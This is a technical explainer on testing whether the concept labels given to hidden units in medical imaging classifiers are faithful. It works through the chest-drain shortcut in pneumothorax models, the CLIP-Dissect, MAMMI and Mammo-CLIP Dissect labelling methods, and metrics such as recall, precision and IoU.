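# Testing whether neuron concept labels are faithful in medical AI

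## What makes the label of a neuron or other hidden unit faithful?

Developers train a neural network to read chest X-rays by giving it many thousands of them, along with the findings for each. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers fit those findings. Nobody decides in advance what the parts inside should respond to. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards, often by attaching a short label, such as "calcification" or "pneumothorax", to each neuron or other hidden unit. A label is faithful if it correctly describes what the unit computes. A false label can still sound right, so a doctor who reads it can't easily tell that it is wrong.

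### The parts of a chest X-ray classifier

A chest X-ray classifier takes an image and returns a score for each finding on a fixed list. It computes the scores in layers, each of which combines the numbers from the layer before into new numbers. The first layer works on the brightness of the pixels, and the last gives the scores. A unit is any part of the network that gives one number per image, called its activation. Units between the pixels and the scores are hidden units. The simplest is a single neuron. In image networks, this is often a convolutional channel, which applies one small filter across the whole image; averaging the results gives the single number. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, count any function that turns an input into one number as a unit, so a weighted mix of neurons also qualifies.

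A vision-language model can score how well a phrase fits a picture, so it can be used to label units. CLIP-Dissect does this for general image networks. *Mask-Free Neuron Concept Annotation for Interpreting Neural Networks in Medical Domain* (Kim, Ahn and Kim, 2024) labels the units of a chest X-ray classifier with MedCLIP, a vision-language model for chest radiographs. MedCLIP is the labelling model, meaning that it chooses the words, and the candidate labels come from 1,361 nouns in radiology reports.

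A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active for any one image. Each feature is a hidden unit that researchers hope will be easier to name than a neuron. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) built such autoencoders on MedCLIP and had another model, MedGemma, name the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), ten features recovered 87.8% of the original representation's performance on later tasks.

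### A drain under the name of a disease

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. Consider a hypothetical unit in a chest X-ray classifier whose activation is high whenever the image shows a drain and near zero otherwise, whatever the state of the lung. A labelling model receives the unit's top-activating images. Most of them come from patients whose drains were placed to treat a pneumothorax, and the model returns the label "pneumothorax".

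The unit is hypothetical, but chest X-ray classifiers do confuse pneumothorax with the drain used to treat it. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network for a public collection of 112,120 chest films. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The team then marked the drains in the test images and scored the two groups separately by AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this difference because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains. The network did worst on the patients who most needed it, since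 an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually benign. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a similar gap, 0.85 against 0.77, for a second collection, CheXpert.

These gaps alone do not prove that a network responds to the drain. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), Oakden-Rayner checked the labels in the first collection and found that only 60% of the pneumothorax labels were right on films without drains, against 90% overall. A network would score badly on badly labelled films whatever it had learned. Kina and Petersen (2026) give more direct evidence in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. They trained a network on films where drain and disease usually occurred together, then tested it only on films that showed either a collapsed lung without a drain or a drain without a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.23. Random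 label errors would pull an AUC towards 0.5, not far below it, so the network was mostly ranking films with a drain above films with a collapsed lung.

The effect is not the same everywhere. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained simple classifiers on MedCLIP's image network and found an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, their drain annotations were unreliable, as three of five films they inspected by eye were annotated "no drain" but showed one.

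Units much like the hypothetical one exist. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) took the 120 sparse autoencoder features that best separated pneumothorax films from others, and a language model judged that 24 of them marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. In their training set, every pneumothorax film showed a drain and no other film did, so no statistic over those films could have distinguished the label "drain" from the label "pneumothorax".

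### Three claims behind one word

Someone who writes "pneumothorax" next to a unit may be claiming any of three things.

The activation claim is that the unit is active on images that contain the concept and inactive on others. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate how a label can fail either part of this claim, using a unit that is active only on pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" is too narrow because it leaves out the cat, while "animal" is too broad because it includes the three pictures on which the unit is inactive. They consider a good label to be a readable approximation of the function from input to activation, and they set aside labels that describe a unit's effect on the output.

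The use claim says that the network uses the unit as evidence of the concept when it produces its output. If this holds for a unit labelled "pneumothorax", turning the unit down should lower the pneumothorax score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, requires both claims to hold. By its standard, a neuron stands for "blue" if it is strongly active at the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and manipulating it shifts the output towards or away from blue.

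The meaning claim is about the word. It says that the label means what clinicians mean by it.

An example from a language model shows that the activation claim can hold when the use claim fails. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked the model for the colour of grass and found two features that were both active on the word "green" and looked alike by the usual descriptions. Inhibiting the first changed the answer to "red", but the answer stayed the same when they inhibited the second. When the task was instead to give the hexadecimal code for green, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. A use claim should therefore specify which output the unit affects.

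Something similar happens across a whole layer in chest X-ray networks. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) could read a patient's sex from the activations of six networks with an AUC of 0.942. But when they removed the linear trace of sex and retrained the final classifier, its AUC for the findings fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUC by 0.018, the most of any of the 24 characteristics they tried. A more flexible method could still recover sex after the linear removal, so the result limits linear use but does not rule out other kinds.

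For the hypothetical drain unit, the use claim holds but the activation claim fails. The classifier has learned that drains are associated with pneumothorax, so the unit contributes to the pneumothorax score, and setting its activation to zero lowers that score, as it should if the label is right. But the activation claim is false for every patient with a collapsed lung and no drain, and for every patient whose drain is still in place after the lung has re-expanded.

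A unit can also affect outputs that its label does not suggest. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that writes chest X-ray reports. The label "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery" predicted one feature's activity well (0.86, where 1 is perfect). When the researchers increased this feature's activity, a report that had ruled out a pneumothorax now described one. Some of this may be a side effect of the intervention, which changed the model's internal state at every word. Across all the features they tried, the same intervention had no observable effect in about 35% of cases.

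The meaning claim can fail even when the other two hold. A clinician reading about lungs takes "emphysema" to mean a disease that destroys lung tissue. But Oakden-Rayner found that 86% of the films labeled "emphysema" in the public collection showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin. Software had extracted the labels from written reports, which use the word for both conditions, and this may have caused the mix-up. If a unit were active on air under the skin and raised the classifier's "emphysema" score, the name "emphysema" would fit the dataset's labels, but a clinician would take it to mean the lung disease.

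### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. They wrote about language systems. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may then be the worst case.

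A radiologist who examines the drain unit is in much the same position. "Pneumothorax" is an expected label inside a pneumothorax classifier, and the top-activating images seem to confirm it because most of those patients did have the disease. The radiologist has no reason to question this false label, but would question the true one, "chest drain", because it looks odd. Labels of this kind may also be needed to justify decisions about patients. Kim and colleagues motivate their labelling method with the demand for transparency in European data protection law.

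Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing whether it is faithful, because people who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that users perform better with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would perform better with the highlights because highlighted content words would mark the right answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

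The rule seems a little too strict for unit labels. A radiologist who says that a label looks right is measuring plausibility, but one who marks which films show a drain, without seeing the activations, is supplying facts that anyone can then compare with the activations.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since explanations simplify and so lose something. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs. The drain unit shows why the inputs matter. On a test set where 80% of the pneumothoraces have drains, it would be active on 80% of the pneumothoraces, which looks respectable, but on none of the untreated ones. There is still no agreed way to measure the degree of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes faithfulness as an open problem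 because researchers have to use indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results across tasks and models.

### When one label is the wrong kind of answer

The drain unit is mislabelled, but it does have a single true description. Other units, called polysemantic, have none because they respond to several unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in an image network that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one that responds to donuts and carrots. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units and so has to share units among them. Researchers disagree about how much units are shared. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons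 in language models do as well as sparse autoencoder features on at least one measure, sparsity.

"Cat face" is true of the first neuron but doesn't cover the cars, and no other single word would do better. Most methods still give each neuron one description, according to *NeuronScope* (2026), but some researchers have tried alternatives. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes labels that join concepts with a logical "or", as in "cat OR dog", and labels that weight them, as in three parts dog to two parts cat. The method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) sorts a unit's high-activation inputs into clusters and describes each cluster separately. In the 2024 work with MedCLIP, Kim and colleagues kept every concept whose score was above 95% of the highest score.

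More complex labels are easier to fit, so their errors are easier to miss. A label with enough terms joined by "or" can cover any set of images. For the drain unit, "pneumothorax OR chest drain" would cover every active image and seem cautious, but it would wrongly predict that the unit is active on images of collapsed lungs without a drain.

Sparse autoencoders split a layer into units that are each supposed to have one meaning, but this does not guarantee that the units' labels are faithful. Bouzid and colleagues labelled nearly all of 16,384 features in the report-writing model, then checked how well each label predicted the feature's activity on new examples. Scores were below 0.5, the level of guessing, for 46% of the features and above 0.75 for only 1.8%. A feature for chest tubes was among the best, at 0.96.

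### Which test bears on which claim

A test can support one of the three claims without settling the other two. The last column gives the expected result for the hypothetical drain unit labeled "pneumothorax".

| Test | Claim it addresses | Result for the drain unit |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of activation over many images | Activation claim | Good if most pneumothorax images show a drain, poor on untreated patients |
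| Clinicians mark what they see in the images | Meaning claim | Drains on all the active images, collapsed lungs on only some |
| Edits that add or remove the concept in an image | Activation claim, with the rest of the image unchanged | Activation drops when the drain goes, though the lung is still collapsed |
| Ablation: setting the unit to zero or another fixed value | Use claim | The pneumothorax score falls, as the label predicts |

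Asking clinicians only whether a label seems right measures its plausibility and doesn't test any of the three claims. Trials on networks where the right label is known check whether the tests themselves can tell a true label from a false one.

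## How are labels assigned automatically, and where do errors enter?

To label a unit automatically, researchers need a set of images on which to record its activations (the probing dataset), a supply of candidate words, and a way to identify what each image shows. In early work, people outlined the objects in the images by hand. Most medical methods now use a vision-language model instead, which is much cheaper but introduces its own errors.

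### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labels each unit by how well its activations outline a known concept. It uses Broden, a collection of everyday images in which most of the objects, parts and materials have outlines accurate to the pixel. A convolutional channel has an activation at every position of a coarse grid over the image, which shows where it is active and how strongly. For each unit, the method finds the activation level that only 0.5% of positions exceed across the whole dataset, and marks the area above that level in each image. It then compares the marked area with the outlines of every concept. The score is the overlap between the two, as a share of the area they cover together. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit is labeled with the highest-scoring one.

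A threshold of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds because the marked area is tiny by design. In a medical dataset with complete outlines, a concept that fills more than an eighth of the total image area could never pass, even if the unit were active only inside it, and the lungs on chest X-rays might well be that large.

Bau and colleagues had crowd workers look at 15 highlighted image patches per unit and judge whether a label described most of them. For the last convolutional layer of one network, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that people had written. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden had too few words for simple colours and textures. These percentages exclude units that people could not interpret. They also measure only whether a label seems plausible for the top-activating images, and the activation claim requires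 more than that.

In a second experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are worth labelling. They replaced the units of a layer with random mixtures of them that kept all the layer's information. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so the original units in that network matched human concepts much better than arbitrary mixtures did.

Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2020), in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, used the method on three networks that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. They found units that seemed to mark the whole tumour, the swelling around it (oedema), or the white and grey matter of the brain. The white and grey matter units are the most interesting, since nobody had trained the networks to find those tissues. But their labels have the weakest support, because the dataset had outlines only for the tumour regions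 and the researchers recognised the other concepts by eye.

Two of their choices probably made the units look tidier than they are. They raised the cut-off from the top 0.5% of positions to the top 1% because this gave the best visual results and scores. They also removed specks from the marked area and kept only its largest connected piece inside the brain. If a unit was active on the tumour and on a smaller, separate patch of healthy tissue, this step would have removed the healthy patch before scoring, and the unit would have looked like a pure tumour unit.

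### CLIP-Dissect

Outlines take a lot of work to draw, and Network Dissection cannot find a concept that nobody has outlined. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids outlines by using CLIP, a vision-language model trained on pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers of the same length. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a score that is high when the phrase fits the image.

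The method first scores every image in the probing dataset against every phrase in the vocabulary. The scores form a matrix P with one row per image (N rows) and one column per phrase (M columns). This step does not use the network under study.

The researchers then run that network on the same N images and record the unit's activation on each. For a convolutional channel, they average the activation over the positions in the image. The result is the unit's activation vector, a column of N numbers.

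Finally, the method compares the activation vector with each column of P and labels the unit with the phrase whose column matches best. The choice of similarity measure greatly affects how often the label is right. Oikarinen and Weng tested several measures on the output units of an image classifier, where the right label is the name of the class. Cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two lists of numbers, gave the right name for 15.9% of the units, while SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information) gave it for 95.0%. Cosine similarity probably did worse because it gives too much weight to the many images on which a unit is barely active.

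SoftWPMI first turns the CLIP scores into probabilities. For an image *x* and a phrase *t*,

$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{e^{a P_{x,t}}}{\sum_s e^{a P_{x,s}}}$$

where the sum runs over all phrases *s* in the vocabulary and *a* is a constant, set to 10. The probabilities for one image therefore add up to 1.

Suppose we knew exactly which images show the unit's concept. We could then multiply together the probabilities of a phrase over those images, and prefer the phrase with the highest product. Since we don't know, each image gets a weight *w*(*x*), the assumed chance that it belongs to the set. The weight is 0.998 for the image with the highest activation, falls in a straight line to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all the rest. An image in the set multiplies the product by *p*(*t*|*x*), and an image outside it leaves the product unchanged, so the expected factor is 1 − *w*(*x*) + *w*(*x*)*p*(*t*|*x*).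 Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_x \log\big(1 - w(x) + w(x)\,p(t \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

The term *p*(*t*) is the same product, computed with each unit's own weights and averaged over all units in the layer. Subtracting its logarithm penalises phrases that fit every unit about equally well, as "radiograph" might in a chest X-ray network. The constant λ, here 1, sets the strength of the penalty.

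The label depends directly on only 100 images. If CLIP gives a phrase zero probability on the unit's top image, the sum falls by 6.2. A zero on the hundredth image lowers the sum by 3.5, and images ranked below that have no effect on it.

The drain unit from the previous section shows how this method can favour a false label. Suppose that its top 100 films all show a drain and that 80 also show a pneumothorax. The labelling model recognises the disease fairly well, giving "pneumothorax" a probability of 0.5 on those 80 films and 0 on the other 20. It is bad at spotting thin tubes and gives "drain" a probability of 0.1 on every film. The sum is about −140 for "pneumothorax" and −217 for "drain", so the false label scores much higher even though it fits fewer of the films. The subtraction can change this lead, and "drain" can still win if other units in the layer fit "pneumothorax" better than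 this one does. A unit's label therefore depends partly on which other units share its layer.

The 95% accuracy is for output units, with the right class name always among the candidates. The right label for a hidden unit is unknown, so Oikarinen and Weng tested those labels indirectly. In one automatic test, they took the hidden unit that contributed most to a classifier's answer and guessed the image's class from that unit's label. The guess was right for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels and 3.4% with Network Dissection's. They did not expect high figures, since the unit with the largest contribution often has a different role from the class. They also had two evaluators look at the ten top-activating images of 50 units in each of five layers, in two networks. The evaluators gave the labels an average of 0.655 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a larger study, crowd workers gave the labels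 an average of 3.57 out of 5, but they also gave 2.61 to labels picked at random from the vocabulary, so people are fairly generous judges of labels. The labels fitted the top 0.1% of images by activation well, but images from the top 1% and 5% were often only loosely related to them.

### MAMMI and chest X-rays

MAMMI, the chest X-ray method of Kim and colleagues, works the same way but uses MedCLIP instead of CLIP. Its candidate concepts are single nouns that TextBlob, a general-purpose language tool, extracted automatically from the reports in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays. MAMMI also varies how many images represent a unit, because some findings are much rarer than others, and a fixed number of images would include many that don't show the rare ones.

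Because MAMMI keeps every concept that scores close to the best one, a unit can have more than one label. In the last hidden layer, Kim and colleagues found more than one concept for 361 of the 1,024 units (35.2%). This number is hard to interpret because some of these units may be polysemantic, but two near-synonyms would also count as more than one concept, as would a disease and the device that treats it.

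The researchers scored the method on the classifier's output units, whose names are known. They measured how similar each label was to the correct name and counted exact matches. MAMMI did better than Network Dissection, even when both chose from the same list of concepts. They also found that methods made for everyday images did not work well on chest X-rays without changes. They attributed this to the lack of clinical terms and to some findings being much rarer than others.

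However, the test is small. The collection used to train the classifier has 14 findings, so one output unit per finding would give only 14 units to check. Output units should also be easier to label than hidden units, since training pushes each one directly towards a named finding. The 1,024 hidden units have no comparable score because nobody knows their correct labels. Even for output units, a mismatch does not always mean the label is wrong, because the unit may have learned something other than the finding it is named after, a concern that one of the paper's peer reviewers raised.

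### Mammo-CLIP Dissect

In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to networks for mammography, the X-ray imaging of the breast. Their labelling model, Mammo-CLIP, was trained on mammograms paired with reports. Two radiologists helped compile the vocabulary of 763 concepts. Of these, 369 are mammographic and come from the standard reporting system for breast imaging (BI-RADS), the findings in a public dataset and the radiologists. The other 394 are ordinary words, such as "goblet", for materials, objects, colours and things in nature. They serve as a rough control because a mammography network has no obvious use for them.

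The researchers count a concept as learned by a layer if its SoftWPMI score reaches the layer's average over all units and concepts. By this standard, the mammography-trained network had learned 240 of the 369 mammographic concepts (65%) and 58 of the 394 others (15%), or 298 of 763 in total. The difference is encouraging, but part of it may come from the labelling model, which was trained on mammography reports and so had little training in telling household objects apart. The threshold is also low, because some scores in any layer must reach the average. Even an untrained network would therefore appear to have learned some concepts if tested on its own.

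After removing near-duplicates, Salahuddin and colleagues found 54 mammographic concepts that the network had missed. Of these, 24 belong to ultrasound or MRI and don't appear on mammograms, so missing them is correct. Another six concern architectural distortion, a subtle disturbance in the pattern of breast tissue that matters for diagnosis. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few examples of it. Equally, the labelling model may be unable to recognise it, or few of the probing images may show it. In either of these cases, the network could have learned the concept without the labels showing it.

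They also compared the network before and after further training to find suspicious calcifications, which are small deposits of calcium. Afterwards, the last layer matched seven concepts for the shape of calcifications instead of four. Most of the new ones, such as "eggshell calcification", are benign kinds, while the layer no longer matched "amorphous calcification", which can indicate cancer. This does not necessarily mean that the extra training made the network worse at finding cancer, because a concept can lose its match when its score falls just below the average. The researchers also suspect that the units may follow the word "calcification" more than the exact kind.

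Unlike Kim and colleagues, they did not score the labels against output units with known names. Their evidence for individual units comes from selected examples, such as unit 242, whose five best concepts all contain the word "calcification". The five mammograms that activate this unit most all show several calcifications, and a radiologist confirmed three of the five concepts. The other two were "secretory calcification", which did not appear in the images, and "stable calcification", which a single mammogram cannot show because it means the calcification has not changed since an earlier mammogram.

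Norsk Regnesentral, the Norwegian Computing Center, later repeated the main analysis with the same image network and vocabulary and confirmed that clinically meaningful concepts emerge across the layers as the original paper describes. The procedure therefore gives consistent results, but it could still make the same mistake every time. The centre then tried the method on its own classifier, which had learned from images without reports. That classifier's units matched the concepts less well, and more of them had labels unrelated to mammography.

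### The implant unit

The other featured example in *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* is unit 451, which Salahuddin and colleagues probed on 84 mammograms, 42 with breast implants and 42 without. They chose implants because even a non-expert can see them. Four of the unit's five top-activating images show an implant, and four of its five best concepts mention one. They take this as a sign that single units can specialise in clinically meaningful concepts.

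Four out of five sounds like a strong preference, but half of the images show implants. If a unit had no preference at all, its top five would be a random draw of 5 images from the 84, and there are 30,872,016 such draws. The number with exactly four implants is 111,930 × 42 = 4,701,060, since there are 111,930 ways to choose four of the implant images and 42 ways to choose the remaining one. Another 850,668 draws consist of five implant images. The chance of at least four is therefore

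$$\frac{4{,}701{,}060 + 850{,}668}{30{,}872{,}016} \approx 0.18$$

or about 18%.

This would be weak evidence even if unit 451 had been chosen in advance, but it was one of many candidates. If the units are numbered in order, the layer has at least 450 of them. Even if no unit in the layer responded more strongly to implants than to other images, we would expect about 80 of those 450 to have four or more implants in their top five, and about 12 to have five. The network may well have an implant unit, since implants are large and easy to see, but the top five images are very weak evidence that unit 451 is one.

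Phrases that share the word "implant" are likely to get similar scores on any image, so four such phrases are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. One of the unit's concepts was "peri-implant fluid", which mammograms cannot show.

The way the score was calculated is also a problem. For their large probing dataset, the researchers used each unit's top 100 images, as in CLIP-Dissect. When only 84 images were available, they used all 84, so they didn't exclude the images on which the unit is inactive, as selecting top images is meant to do. The unit can then affect its own label only through the order of the images, because higher-ranked images get larger weights. If the weights were equal, the sum for each concept would be the same for every unit in the layer and would equal the term that SoftWPMI subtracts, so every concept would score zero for every unit.

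The weights differ, so the order still has some influence. If they fall over the same range as in CLIP-Dissect, an image that clearly lacks the concept lowers the concept's score by 6.2 at the top of the ranking and by 3.5 at the bottom, where the unit is least active. It would be useful to count how many other units got an implant label from the same 84 images. If many did, the label may reflect the choice of images more than it reflects unit 451. Looking at the unit's activations on all 84 mammograms would be better still, because it would show whether the unit separates the two groups.

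### A closed vocabulary always returns a word

CLIP-Dissect gives each unit the best-matching phrase on its list, even if none fits well. The probabilities for an image have to add up to 1, so if the right phrase is missing, its share goes to the other phrases. Oikarinen and Weng describe an early-layer unit that CLIP-Dissect labeled "music", though neither people nor a rival method could interpret it.

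They estimate that 20–30% of the units in their two networks have no simple description. Keeping only the labels above a minimum score helped with these units, raising the average rating from 0.655 to 0.75. The labels below that score averaged 0.53. They chose the minimum to reach 0.75 on everyday images, so it would need to be set again for X-rays.

MAMMI's concepts are single words, but many medical terms are phrases, so the right label may be missing from its list. Such a list could include "tube" but not "chest tube", and "tube" alone doesn't distinguish a chest tube from a breathing tube.

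Free-text labelling avoids the fixed list. In *CXR-LanIC* (2025), the language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet is given the chest X-rays that most strongly activate a unit, along with excerpts from their reports, and describes the pattern they share. Its descriptions can fall under "device" or "artifact" as well as under diseases, so it could label the drain unit correctly. However, most of the reports on that unit's X-rays would mention a pneumothorax, so the model could easily give that as the label instead. The model is also told to describe a common pattern, whether or not there is one.

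This method also gives poor labels to poor units. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, a language model used feature descriptions to search for abdominal CT scans. For one network, the model picked a mixture of MRI and CT features, and the search returned chest images. The same search with another network's features found the right scans.

### Concepts that occur together

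If two things nearly always appear in the same images, a method that uses only those images can't distinguish which of them the unit responds to. CLIP-Dissect labelled one unit "underwater" when it was probably responding to blue, and another "zebra" when it was probably responding to stripes. The human annotators also made the "underwater" mistake, so asking people to check the top-activating images would not have caught it.

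Medical images contain many pairs of things that occur together, because doctors treat what they find. Drains appear with collapsed lungs, and surgical clips appear with earlier operations. One advantage of Network Dissection is that it outlines the active area, which can help when the two things are in different places. CLIP-Dissect averages over positions and loses this information. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) instead shows the labelling model contrasting images alongside the images that activate the neuron.

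### What the labelling model cannot see

A vision-language model can only label things it recognises. Oikarinen and Weng warn that their method works well only on images and concepts that CLIP handles well, and may fail on specialised ones. One of their units responded to a white background, which CLIP missed. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate such labels, adds that CLIP is itself hard to interpret, so it may be difficult to find out why it produced a given label.

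Training the labelling model on medical data helps but does not remove the problem. The labels "stable calcification" for unit 242 and "peri-implant fluid" for unit 451 suggest that Mammo-CLIP's choices depended mostly on a keyword in each phrase. Such errors can be hard to spot because the more specific label looks more expert. A radiologist would know that a single mammogram cannot show stability, but a software developer might not.

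### What the probing dataset lacks

The choice of probing images has a large effect on the labels. CLIP-Dissect named 95.0% of the output units correctly with images like those in the classifier's training data, 70.5% with Broden, and 46.2% with CIFAR-100, a set of small everyday pictures. The network and the list of class names were the same each time.

Network Dissection cannot assign a concept that is missing from the probing images, because the overlap is always zero. CLIP-Dissect sometimes can. Using CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds, it found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. A picture of another animal may resemble a heron enough to activate the heron unit and raise CLIP's score for "heron". Most of the dog and bird units still got a wrong label.

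Even within one dataset, the choice of images affects the label. Renzulli and colleagues found that the names MedGemma gave to their features were sensitive to which top-activating images it was shown, and they call for medical experts to check the names. For the drain unit, the important images are those of untreated patients. A hospital's archive may contain few of these images, and none would appear among the top-activating ones because the unit is inactive on them.

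### When a network labels itself

Salahuddin and colleagues ran three main configurations. In two of them, including the one that produced units 242 and 451, the network under study was the image half of the labelling model. In the third, it was a classifier that had started as a copy of that image half.

This makes the labels partly circular. Suppose Mammo-CLIP had learned to mistake a harmless skin marker for a calcification. A unit that responds to the marker would raise the image's score for "calcification". Because the unit would be active on just those images that score highly for the word, the labelling step would label it "calcification". The match would look excellent because the same error affects both the unit's activity and the image scores. Such a label does show which words the model connects with the unit, but supporting the activation claim also requires independent evidence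 of what is in the images, which the label doesn't provide.

Circularity also complicates comparisons between networks. When Salahuddin and colleagues compared a network trained on mammograms with one trained on everyday images, they labelled each with its own version of the labelling model. The everyday version gave labels such as "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet". This may mean that the network had learned little about mammograms, or that its labelling model was bad at naming what it had learned. The Norwegian result is similarly ambiguous. Norsk Regnesentral attributes the poorer match to its classifier having learned from images alone. But if Mammo-CLIP supplied the labels, the classifier was also the only network in the study whose labels came from a different network, and that alone could have lowered the scores.

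An independent labelling model would help to separate these explanations. In an appendix, Salahuddin and colleagues replaced Mammo-CLIP with the general CLIP model, and the labels shifted towards everyday concepts. But they also changed the probing images from mammograms to everyday photographs, so either change could have caused the shift.

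## Does the label predict when the unit activates?

If a label is right, someone who knows only the label should be able to predict which images activate the unit. To test this, researchers record the unit's activation on each image in a set as a vector *a*. They use another source to determine which images show the concept, and record this as a vector *c*, with 1 for each image that shows it, 0 for each that doesn't, and a probability where this is uncertain. A formula compares the two vectors and returns a score.

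Oikarinen and colleagues fitted the tests from 19 earlier studies into this form. The tests differ mainly in the formula and in the source of *c*, which can be annotations, crowd workers, another model or an image generator. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* used an image generator for part of its testing. The test images should exclude those used to produce the label, because a label can fit those by accident.

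### Recall, precision and the scores that combine them

Most formulas need a yes or no for each image, so researchers choose a cut-off, such as the top 5% of activations, and count the unit as active above it. Let *A* be the set of images on which the unit is active and *C* the set that show the concept. In the convention of Oikarinen and colleagues,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}$$

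Here the label is a prediction of whether the unit activates. Recall is then the share of activating images that contain the concept, and precision is the share of images containing the concept that activate the unit. Some papers instead treat the unit as a detector for the concept, which swaps the two names.

Two other scores combine these errors:

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2\,|A \cap C|}{|A| + |C|} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

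F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either of them is low. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap measure that Network Dissection uses, applied here to whole images instead of areas within them. F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order, since F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

Correlation needs no cut-off, so it also uses the differences between weak and strong activations. For *n* images,

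$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

where μ is the mean of a vector and σ its standard deviation. It is 1 if the activations follow the concept exactly and 0 if there is no linear relation.

### The drain unit in numbers

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 chest X-rays. Of these, 300 show a pneumothorax, 100 show a chest drain and 90 show both. The drain unit activates on exactly the 100 X-rays with drains, but is labeled "pneumothorax".

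| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 90 | 10 |
| Unit inactive | 210 | 9,690 |

Recall is 90/100, or 0.90, so anyone who looks only at the films that activate the unit will find the label convincing. Accuracy, the share of films on which label and activity agree, is 97.8%. But precision is 90/300, or 0.30, because the unit is inactive on 210 of the 300 collapsed lungs. F1 is 0.45, IoU is 0.29 and the correlation is 0.51. The correct label, "chest drain", would score 1 on all these measures.

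Accuracy is high because the vast majority of films show neither a pneumothorax nor a drain, and the label counts as correct on all of them. A label that applies to none of the films, such as "giraffe", would have an even higher accuracy of 99.0%, because it would be wrong only on the 100 films that activate the unit.

AUC is also misleading here. It is the chance that the label ranks a random active film above a random inactive one, with ties counting half, and "pneumothorax" gets 0.94. The 210 collapsed lungs that the unit misses are 70% of the patients with the disease but only 2% of the inactive films, so they hardly affect the AUC. Many important X-ray findings are rare, so this problem will come up often.

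### Which scores notice a bad label

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by damaging a correct label and checking whether the score fell. Their missing-labels test removes the concept tag from a random half of the images that have it, which imitates a label that is too narrow. Their extra-labels test adds the tag to random images until twice as many have it, which imitates a label that is too broad.

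Applied to the drain unit, the two tests give the following scores, shown next to those for the false label.

| Score | "Pneumothorax" | "Chest drain", half the drains missing | "Chest drain", 100 random films added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
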